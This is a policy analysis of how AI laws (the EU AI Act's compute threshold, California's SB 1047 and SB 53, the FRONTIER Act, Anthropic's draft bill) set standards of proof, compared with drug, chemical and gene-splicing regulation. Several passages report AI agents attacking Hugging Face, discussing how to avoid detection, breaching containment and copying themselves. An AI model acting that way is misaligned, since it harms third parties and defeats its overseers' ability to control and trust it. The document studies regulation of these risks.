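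The paper cites no study, incident or figure, though it refers to existing EU laws and G7 principles. It sets a high standard of proof for sanctions but offers no evidence that a voluntary code would work, although such codes were no better tested than the rules it opposes.

France, Germany and Italy also made a commercial argument that weakened their case. An earlier idea would have bound only large, mostly American developers to the code. The three governments feared that smaller European developers would lose trust and customers because of this exemption, despite its apparent advantage, according to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. If customers prefer companies that follow rules, regulation has some commercial value as well as a cost.

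Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, said Europe had to regulate applications rather than technology if it wanted to play in the top AI league. After the deal, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) replied that anyone who wants to play in the Champions League must follow its rules. He thought even models trained with 10²⁴ operations carried safety and cybersecurity risks too serious for self-regulation, which would have justified a threshold a tenth of the one negotiators chose.

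| Evidence in the 2023 debate | Class | What it could support |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's estimated 100 million users in two months | Economic figure | Covering general-purpose models in some way |
| The pause letter; a November letter in which AI experts warned the German government against dropping foundation models | Expert statement | Concern among experts, but no particular duty |
| The research service's briefing | Expert statement | Rules on privacy, copyright and disinformation |
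| A June letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the act would harm Europe's competitiveness | Expert statement | Companies' opposition, but not the size of the cost |
| The G7 principles and existing EU digital laws | Example of another law | The feasibility of a code of conduct |

The final act lists more serious dangers, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. Its recitals, the numbered paragraphs in which EU legislators explain a law, attribute this list to "international approaches" without naming any.

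### Negotiations without a transcript

Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle most EU laws in closed meetings called trilogues, and nobody publishes a transcript. The last trilogue on the AI Act began on December 6, 2023, with a 22-hour session, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. By its end, the negotiators had reached a provisional agreement on foundation models that was close to a compromise the Commission had suggested.

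The public record consists of the 2021 proposal, the two institutions' positions, the plenary debates and some Council papers, including Spain's note, which officials originally marked for restricted circulation. A&O Shearman's *EU AI Act* reports that the agreed text became public through a leak. These documents show when the wording changed, but not who proposed a change or what evidence that person offered behind closed doors.

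### Where the threshold came from

Spain's November note contains two automatic tests. Negotiators would presume that a model had "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and that it had a significant effect on the EU market if it had at least 10,000 registered business users. Either test could bring the model under the stricter rules. Spain's explanation of the proposal gives no reason for either number.

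Both numbers match earlier laws. President Biden had used 10²⁶ in an executive order four weeks before, and the EU's Digital Markets Act uses 10,000 business users to help identify dominant online platforms. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* confirms that the final agreement borrowed elements of the Digital Markets Act. The match suggests copying but does not prove it, and a number chosen for online platforms may not suit AI models.

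Nine days later, a compromise text seen by Euractiv set the compute threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations, and made the number of business users one of several criteria for a case-by-case decision, according to Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023). The two changes may have been a trade, though no published document confirms this. No known model had passed 10²⁶ operations in 2023, so Spain's version would have relied mainly on the user test to cover existing models. Once negotiators dropped that test as an automatic trigger, they needed a compute threshold low enough to cover at least one model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

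According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, the Commission said at a press briefing on the Monday after the deal that the compute threshold was meant to capture the current generation of frontier models. It also said lawmakers had not considered whether the threshold would apply to GPT-4 or Google's Gemini. These statements are hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold to capture current models requires some idea of how much compute they used. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* called it completely unclear whom the strictest rules were for.

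The act's recitals justify using compute by calling it one of the relevant approximations of a model's capabilities, but they do not justify the number chosen as the threshold. In a later set of questions and answers, the European Commission cited an Epoch AI estimate that training a model at the threshold would cost tens of millions of euros. That estimate helps show which companies could afford to train such a model, but not whether the model would be dangerous. The fullest scholarly defence came five months after the deal, when Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that compute is the most suitable measure for deciding which models deserve further scrutiny, because it correlates with capabilities and risks and regulators can quantify it.

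### What the Commission's researchers found

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, had advised on the act since 2020, but it began studying the technical questions in the new chapter only after the December deal. It concluded that it needed more research and later recruited 15 outside experts. One of the six resulting reports, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), examines the threshold in detail but does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues wrote only that negotiators had "likely" chosen 10²⁵ to match the most advanced models of the time, so even researchers working closely with the Commission had to infer the reason.

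The compute used in an ordinary training run is fairly easy to estimate. Processing one token takes about two operations for each active parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Total compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* is the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7% more.

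Deciding which compute to count is harder. If a developer combines ten models that each used 10²⁵ operations, the total could be 10²⁶, or 10²⁵ if only the largest model counts. Erben and colleagues preferred to count only the largest, while admitting that a developer could use this method to hide compute. They would also leave out the compute that other models use to generate training data, although the act's recitals list generating such data among the techniques that should count.

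Erben and colleagues mainly recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶. They estimated that the compute behind frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in 17 to 20 months. If 10²⁵ marked the frontier in December 2023, it was a tenth of the frontier by the summer of 2025, when developers' duties under the act began. They also forecast how many models would pass 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026. The plausible range ran from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to be much use to a regulator in predicting its workload.

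Their argument for a higher threshold depends mostly on that workload. They wrote that earlier models probably do not pose systemic risks, but also that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk is "poorly understood". This approach fits the act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares models with the most advanced ones, so the threshold should rise with the frontier. But if the purpose is to catch dangerous models, the threshold may need to fall, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

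### How new evidence enters

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated and included several ways to correct it. Under Article 51, a model above the threshold is presumed to pose a systemic risk, and the Commission must update the threshold when technology changes. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception, so the burden of proof is on the developer, as Pinsent Masons describes. Developers of models that pose a systemic risk have extra duties, including safety evaluations and incident reports.

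The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which addresses Newsom's objection about smaller models. An annex lists the evidence the Commission should consider, including the model's size, training data, benchmark results and number of users. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a panel of independent scientists, who must set out the facts and their reasons. The panel may also issue an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU.

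These routes opened slowly. The Commission appointed the panel in June 2026, ten months after the duties began. In February it had given a review of the compute threshold higher priority for the year than work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This postponed the more informative work, because the criteria include evidence about what a model can do. By April the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold either, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably exceed it within months.

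The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, 12 days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the number of models reached the top of the range that Erben and colleagues forecast, the unit would have 56 models to cover per person.

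In the panel's first known contribution, its members helped the Commission's AI Office write requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after a special meeting on October 9, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. Senator Blumenthal had asked OpenAI for a similar list in September, but the Commission can fine a company that withholds an answer. The Commission's account of the panel's work up to late November mentions no qualified alert.

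### Delay and simplification

In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the act, covering both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. France and Germany wanted a higher compute threshold to reduce the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both arguments were about cost. Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported revising the threshold, so support for changing it was not limited to companies that wanted fewer duties.

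The Commission refused a general pause, but in November 2025 it proposed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament adopted its position on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the EU (2026), five weeks before OpenAI's admission, so the attack could not have influenced the vote. The new law postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2027, and rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. It did not change when enforcement begins for general-purpose models. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the law also added two prohibitions and gave the AI Office new powers.

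The legislators' main evidence for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to show compliance were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025, a timeline Parliament's research service has since updated. Only one standard had appeared by October 2026. The lack of standards is a respectable reason to postpone a duty, but it is not evidence that the risks are small. Meta similarly complained that SB 1047 relied on standards that did not exist.

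Simpler programs have a longer record of documented failures than general-purpose models, as California's staff noted in 2025. If the strength of the evidence of harm had decided which rules applied first, the EU would have delayed those for general-purpose models. Missing standards can't fully explain the order either, because by October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It relied instead on a code of practice that independent experts had finished in July 2025 after consulting the companies.

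## Standards of proof written into the bills

European legislators left much of the detail of their rules for general-purpose models to a code of practice, while the American bills put more of it in the statute, often in a single adjective. A danger may have to be "unreasonable", "foreseeable", "material" or "imminent" before a duty or restriction applies, and none of the bills assigns a probability to any of these words.

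### Who must show what

| Text | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | The developer: reasonable assurance that its model poses no unreasonable risk of a critical harm | Before training, and again before release |
| SB 53, September 2025 | The developer: how it handles foreseeable and material risks. The Attorney General: that the developer broke the law or its own framework | At release; after a violation |
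| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | The largest developers: that benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce: adequate evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk | Continuously; at a hearing after a suspension has begun |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | The Commerce Department: a foreseeable and imminent risk | In court, before any suspension |

SB 1047 placed the heaviest burden on developers. According to a summary by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version required a developer to have a written protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that it would not produce a model posing an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. "Reasonable assurance" describes how sure the developer must be that its model's risk stays below the "unreasonable" level. Accountants use the same phrase to mean high but not absolute confidence. The developer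 also had to name tests "sufficient" to give this assurance, although there was no agreement at the time on which tests were sufficient.

The state also had to meet a standard of proof once a model was in use. The Attorney General needed reasonable cause to believe that a developer had broken the law, and a court could order a full shutdown only in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety. Even the strictest California bill therefore made it harder to shut down a model than to prevent its release.

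SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. This standard is easy to meet, since a warning in a company's own system card could make a risk foreseeable. Meeting it has mild consequences, because the definition mainly determines which dangers a developer must write about. The Attorney General has to prove that a developer broke its published framework, failed to report or made a materially false statement. According to the analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the September text excuses false statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so a developer that wrongly calls its model safe has not necessarily broken the law.

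New York's RAISE Act used an "unreasonable risk" standard when the Legislature passed it in June 2025. A 2026 amendment adopted the terms of California's SB 53, so the two laws now describe the danger in much the same words.

The FRONTIER Act closely copies California's definition and adds a test of how much risk is acceptable. Under the U.S. House text, a very large developer's safeguards must ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This test is more precise than "unreasonable", but a company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that expectation to justify a larger chance of mass death. A licensed outside evaluator makes the judgment. The evaluator can lose its licence if a model it approved falls short, unless it shows that it had identified the fault and the developer ignored its advice. Someone injured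 in a catastrophe could sue the evaluator only by proving wilful misconduct with "clear and convincing evidence", which is much harder than showing that an approved model fell short.

The act also lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, takes effect on delivery and lasts up to 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence", a phrase the act does not define, supports the order. A final order requires a written finding with its factual basis, and lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. A judge can overturn a final order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, but would not independently decide whether the model is dangerous.

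The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. Read literally, the definition covers a model that creates such a risk today, even if the catastrophe might be years away. Developers would argue that Congress meant an imminent catastrophe, and a court would have to choose between the two readings.

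### Fifty people or a billion dollars

| Text | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | What counts together |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million | For cyberattacks, one incident or several related ones |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | – |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | One incident, scheme or course of conduct |
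| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | A single incident |

Nobody in the debates offered evidence for these figures, or for California's change from 100 people to 50. Others then copied California's figures. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, recommended a definition of catastrophic risk in line with SB 53's. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said in October that the threshold in the company's draft bill came directly from California law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which quotes Cimino at length, describes the thresholds as a compromise between worried people who wanted them lower and an industry that wanted them higher.

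The change from 100 people to 50 made SB 53 look stricter, but other edits narrowed it. The July text in the staff analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added up the damage from a whole scheme or course of conduct. If a model acting on its own stole $300 million from each of four banks over several weeks, the $1.2 billion total would have passed the July threshold. Under the September text, it would pass only if a court treated the four thefts as one incident. The September text also does not count any fall in the value of shares.

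A threshold of 100 people or $1 billion in property damage implies a value of $10 million per person, and a threshold of 50 people or $1 billion implies $20 million. These values are rough because the bills count serious injuries as well as deaths. Still, federal agencies routinely put a money value on lives saved when they assess new rules, so legislators could have used that method to check whether the two halves of the threshold matched, but the records do not show anyone doing so.

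Anthropic's draft takes a figure that California used to decide what companies must describe and uses it to decide when officials may intervene. The exact figure matters far more if the government must prove that it would be exceeded before acting. It matters little in a disclosure law, since no developer can distinguish a risk to 60 people from a risk to 90.

### What a search engine could have supplied

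SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form without using a foundation model. This exclusion makes marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond existing tools, part of the definition.

SB 53 does not count a chatbot's answer that only summarises publicly accessible information, however harmful. If a novice asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium, for example, the law excludes a summary of a published method that any search engine would find. Suppose the novice then tries the method, fails and describes what happened, and the chatbot works out the likely mistake and suggests a correction. Every fact in that reply may be in some textbook, as the developer would point out, but no web page diagnoses this person's failure, so the state could argue that the reply has no publicly accessible equivalent. If the diagnosis would normally take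 a specialist, it is also the "expert-level assistance" that the law covers.

The state would still have to show that such help could materially contribute to a catastrophe, which requires comparing what people can do with and without the model. If five of 100 novices complete a procedure with a search engine and 15 of another 100 complete it with the chatbot, the chatbot group's success rate is 15%, but the model has added only ten percentage points. A chatbot that merely repeated public sources might add nothing. The MIT exercise that California's staff cited could not have shown whether a chatbot added anything beyond public sources, but the 2026 study of novices measured what access to models added.

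The FRONTIER Act words the idea differently, covering assistance with a weapon only if the assistance is "not publicly available". Its separate exclusion for public information, like California's, doesn't count what other foundation models provide, but this phrase has no such limit. A developer could therefore argue that help is publicly available once a rival's chatbot offers it. Each new model would then raise the baseline for the next, and the marginal risk of each could look small even as the total risk grew.

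In July 2025, SB 53's list of dangerous capabilities included assisting in a cyberattack. The September definition covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so helping a human hacker no longer counts. The FRONTIER Act partly restores the earlier coverage by adding cyber weapons to the weapons for which assistance counts.

### Duties that create evidence

All these tests depend on measurements, and SB 53 requires developers to publish some of them in their frameworks and transparency reports. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services can be brief. The office's form must cover the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Members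 of the public may also file reports.

The law also sets a standard of proof for whistleblowers. In July 2025, the bill protected employees who had reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities posed a catastrophic risk. By September, they needed reasonable cause to believe either that those activities posed "a specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from such a risk, or that the company had broken the law's disclosure rules. The protection applies to reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It would not cover a public warning like the one Jacob Coxon gave on leaving Anthropic in September 2026.

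The state's first findings were not yet due in early December 2026. Starting January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report on incidents and the Attorney General on whistleblowers. Both reports will contain only anonymised totals. By the same date, the Department of Technology must review recent evidence and recommend changes to the law's definitions of a frontier model and its developers. Outsiders cannot obtain individual incident reports under California's public records law, so they cannot count how many the state received during the year.

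Most of what the public learned about dangerous AI behaviour in 2026 came from OpenAI's admission in July, METR's investigation, the UK institute's tests and Anthropic's account of its models' unintended actions. SB 53 required none of these publications. The law may not even have required a confidential report of the attack on Hugging Face. Loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The clause on deception might apply, because the agents discussed how to avoid detection and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking, not deceit. But the state would also have to show that the agents were deceiving OpenAI itself and that their conduct materially increased catastrophic risk.

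The transparency reports are public, but it is hard to tell how much of this disclosure is due to the law, because a system card satisfies the requirement and the largest developers already published them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Laws of that kind are unlikely to reveal much that was previously hidden.

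### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, *Politico* published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but the department would need a federal court's permission to act.

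Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider how a blocking order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing the order.

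Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary can suspend a model first and defend the decision afterwards, before a court that mostly defers to the Secretary. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to go to court before suspending a model, and the court would not defer to it. The draft would also let evaluators work without a licence and certify themselves, so the department might have to meet a harder test with weaker evidence. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes the FRONTIER Act's procedure as the only way a federal official could restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, and in this respect the two proposals are alike.

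Anthropic's draft would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models because of catastrophic risk. It also appears to add a power to block models, which SB 53 does not give California, but Calvin thinks the overall effect would probably be to make such orders harder to get than they are now. 陈 (2026) observed in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a commentary from the Chinese site Huxiu, that no publicly disclosed AI incident would have met the draft's threshold. The draft's standard concerns what a model might do next, so a model could still meet it, but a judge would have no comparable case to draw on.

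### How high the bar should be

Cimino defended the demanding standard by arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026 somewhat supports this concern. Mowshowitz, who opposes the draft, also takes the risk of abuse seriously, including the use of threats. An official who can suspend a company's main product for 45 days without a judge's approval may be able to get what he wants just by threatening to do so. The tests are also still immature, so a low standard would leave more to the official's discretion.

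The argument for a low standard of proof is that some mistakes cannot be undone. Mowshowitz contrasts AI with workplace and chemical hazards, where a regulator can weigh ordinary harms against benefits, and wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue later. Evidence that harm is imminent may also arrive too late to be useful. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, and a model that has copied itself elsewhere may be as hard to retrieve. The government would depend heavily on an evaluator that the developer had chosen and paid, so a strict test would penalise the government for lacking evidence that the developer controls.

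Both arguments are about the cost of mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a model will cause a catastrophe unless the government blocks it, *D* the cost of the damage, and *C* the cost of blocking a safe model. Assuming that blocking works, leaving the model alone has an expected cost of *p* × *D*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Blocking is better when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C* + *D*). As an invented example, if a long suspension costs $500 million and the damage would be $1 billion, the threshold is about 33%. If the damage would be $100 billion, the threshold is about 0.5%. For a short pause that costs $50 million, it is about 5% even if the damage would be only $1 billion. No single standard of proof therefore suits every danger and every length of suspension.

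The FRONTIER Act partly follows this logic, since it requires less proof for the first 45 days than for the next 90. But it does not require less proof as the possible damage rises, and it keeps judges out of the early stage, when an official with a weak case has the most freedom. Cimino compared the draft's procedure to emergency action on workplace safety, and Mowshowitz points out that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. A judge with that power could provide the same flexibility by granting a short pause on limited evidence and requiring more before extending it. Cimino conceded that the standard "can't be so high that the power never gets used", and said Anthropic would rewrite the sections on state law and was open to discussing the rest.

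## How drugs, chemicals, gene splicing and nanotechnology were debated

No frontier AI bill requires as much of a company as American drug law, under which a drug maker must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But for four decades, companies could keep selling chemicals already on the market unless the regulator proved them dangerous. When Congress set these two standards, it could cite people whom drugs or chemicals had already harmed. It passed no new safety rules for gene splicing or nanotechnology, where the evidence was mostly predictions, as it is with AI.

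### Drugs

Under a 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. But it could start selling the drug if the agency did not act within 60 days, according to the FDA's history. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee began hearings on the drug industry in 1959 because he believed that patients were paying too much and that extravagant advertising misled them, as FDA historian John Swann explains. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, reports that Kefauver's bill to lower prices and tighten control of the industry did not win enough support in the Senate.

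Doctors gave the sedative thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness, and it caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had held up its approval in the United States because she doubted the safety data. But companies could freely give experimental drugs to doctors at the time, and about 20,000 American patients had taken it. The FDA links the drug to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States.

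President Kennedy signed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments on October 10, 1962. They kept the requirement that a drug be safe and added a requirement to prove that it works, according to the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. Thalidomide showed that a drug could do terrible harm, but it was poor evidence for requiring proof that drugs work, because nobody had complained that it failed as a sedative. A trial of whether it helped people sleep would have missed the birth defects unless researchers had enrolled pregnant women. The new requirement had more to do with Kefauver's old complaint about advertising, although Congress dropped most of his provisions on price. Other changes addressed the disaster more directly. According to the FDA, companies could no longer market a drug until the agency approved it, the agency had 180 days for its review, and makers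 had to report harmful effects promptly.

A drug's maker has to supply "substantial evidence" that the drug works. The statute defines this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, wording the Fourth Circuit quoted in *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972). Congress could specify a method because medical researchers already knew how to run controlled trials. The drafters of the AI bills instead chose adjectives such as "unreasonable" and "material".

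The FDA also applied the new standard to old drugs. With the National Academy of Sciences, it assembled 180 specialists in 30 panels. By the early 1980s the programme had assessed more than 3,400 drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. Some makers resisted. The maker of Lutrexin, a drug approved in 1952, went to court after the agency refused it a hearing on its evidence, and the Fourth Circuit ruled for the company.

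Proof of this kind is expensive. *Orphans in the Market* traces the idea of "orphan" drugs, which companies neglect because too few patients need them, to the years after 1962. Critics also complained of a "drug lag" because some new medicines reached British patients years before American ones. Supporters of AI licensing who cite the FDA, as Gary Marcus did before the Senate in 2023, are recommending a model with these drawbacks as well as its protections.

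### Chemicals

The Toxic Substances Control Act grew out of a report that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality published in April 1971. *The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976*, a legislative history in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, describes the evidence available to the council and Congress. The council conceded that scientists did not understand the long-term effects of most chemicals, but it could name many substances that they knew or strongly believed to be dangerous. By 1976 the list included lead, mercury, asbestos and PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals.

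Legislators could also cite an official estimate that environmental causes accounted for 60% to 90% of all cancer. But scientists counted everything other than heredity as environmental, including smoking and diet, so the estimate was weak evidence of how many people industrial chemicals were killing.

Dow Chemical gave Congress a list of 27 existing statutes to argue that no new law was needed. The council had already argued that laws on emissions "generally deal with a problem only after it is manifest". It did not want the general population to serve as a laboratory for discovering which chemicals were harmful.

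The bill took three Congresses, mainly because the two chambers disagreed about checking new chemicals before sale. The Senate wanted makers to submit test results for nearly all of them, while the House wanted results only for those that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already named as likely dangers. By 1976 both chambers agreed that makers should give 90 days' notice of any new chemical, but they nearly deadlocked over whether the EPA could keep one off the market by itself or had to ask a court first. Fifty years later, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill differ on the same question. The compromise let the EPA issue an order, but if the maker objected, the agency had to go to court. The Senate approved the final bill 73 to 6 and the House 360 to 35, and President Ford signed it on October 11.

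The U.S. Congress' *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1976) called the development of data "the responsibility of those who manufacture" chemicals, but its section on testing largely undid this. Before the EPA could order tests, it had to find that a chemical might present an unreasonable risk, that existing data were insufficient and that testing was necessary. Without data, the EPA often could not make the first finding, so it could not order the tests that would have supplied the data. Its one way around this problem was to show that companies made the chemical in large quantities and that a lot of it reached people or the environment.

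Resources' *Controlling toxic substances* doubted that the law gave companies enough reason to look for evidence against their own products. It noted that Shell's own data had led to the cancellation of its pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. Casper and colleagues see the same problem in AI. They quote legal advice warning companies that an opposing lawyer may later use written records of danger in court, and conclude that companies will tend not to keep such records unless the law requires it.

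### The asbestos ruling

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not require safety tests for the tens of thousands of chemicals already in use. To restrict one, the EPA had to show an "unreasonable risk" and then choose the "least burdensome" way of protecting people from it. Asbestos became the test case. The agency started work in 1979, appointed a panel that reviewed more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the rule would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted. The estimated cost was $450 million to $800 million, or $2.2 million to $5.4 million per life.

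In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the EPA's asbestos ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer but asked whether "substantial evidence" supported the rule. The drug law uses the same phrase with a different meaning. Here it meant evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, which can be "something less than the weight of the evidence". This standard is easier to meet than a requirement for controlled trials, but the regulator had to meet it rather than the company.

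The EPA failed mainly because of the words "least burdensome" in the act, which listed the measures available to the agency, from labels to a total ban. The court held that the EPA should have started with the mildest measure, worked out its costs and benefits, and moved to a stricter one only if too much risk remained. The agency had compared only a ban with no further regulation. It had considered labels and tighter workplace rules but had not calculated how many lives they would save or at what cost, so it couldn't show that a ban was necessary.

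The court also criticized how the EPA had counted the ban's benefits. The agency had counted lives saved only up to the year 2000 and treated any saved later as a benefit it could not quantify. Asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and the judges pointed out that a worker aged 20 would still be at risk more than 30 years after the count stopped. On the EPA's figures, banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $43 million to $76 million each. The agency replied that the lives saved after 2000 justified the cost, but the court would not let it rely on a large benefit that it had chosen not to measure. The EPA had also declined to assess the likely substitutes, some of them known carcinogens, so nobody could be sure that the ban would make workplaces safer.

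The court sent the rule back to the EPA, which never reissued it. Only a ban on new uses of asbestos survived, according to the EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. For the next 25 years, the EPA did not use the act to ban any other chemical already on the market.

Nakayama (1992) defended the decision as an example of how judges can prevent wasteful regulation, since a ban also deprives people of a substance's benefits. Many EPA officials and environmental groups concluded that the law was hopeless, because if a ban on asbestos could not meet its test, no ban could. Rothschild (2023), in *Unreasonable Risk*, used the EPA's internal records to argue that the agency was largely to blame. In Rothschild's account, officials overruled many of their own experts by ignoring risks to the general public, leaving out known diseases and assuming that protective equipment would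 shield workers. They then refused to put a money value on the lives saved. Rothschild argues that with fuller figures, the ban's benefits would have exceeded its costs.

The records are good evidence that the analysis was poor, but weaker evidence that a better one would have saved the ban, because the court would still have wanted figures for labels and workplace rules. A similar test for AI would require officials to calculate the effect of stronger safeguards or restricted access before they suspended a model, with even less data than the EPA had.

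### The 2016 reform

Congress rewrote the test for restricting chemicals in 2016 with bipartisan support. The EPA must now decide whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk without considering cost. If the chemical does, the agency must restrict it enough to remove that risk, and it weighs costs and benefits only when choosing among restrictions. Congress also deleted the requirement that the EPA choose the "least burdensome" restriction, and it let the agency order the tests it needs for a review without first finding a risk.

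In return, the chemical industry got protection from state laws, which numbered more than 1,100 by the 2010s. If the EPA finds that a use of a chemical poses no unreasonable risk, states can no longer restrict that use, although laws from before April 2016 remain in force. Rothschild considers this a bad trade. An agency that wants to find no risk can leave some exposures out of its assessment, and Rothschild reports that the first Trump administration did so for several chemicals. States then risked losing their own power to restrict those chemicals. The FRONTIER Act offers a comparable exchange, so its value to supporters of regulation depends on how rigorously federal officials and licensed evaluators would apply it.

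In March 2024, more than 32 years after the ruling, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. In July 1974 a group of them published a letter asking colleagues to postpone certain experiments. They feared that new combinations of genes might spread in *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. They later acknowledged that they had no scientific evidence that the experiments were hazardous.

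Scientists meeting in Asilomar, California, in 1975 agreed to match safeguards to the estimated risk. Riskier work would need more secure laboratories, on a scale from P1 to P4, and weakened bacteria that could not live outside a test tube. The scientists thought they had reassured the public, but newspapers ran scare headlines, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearing two months later, according to Time's *Doomsday*. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, issued guidelines similar to the Asilomar plan. The guidelines bound researchers funded by the NIH but not private companies.

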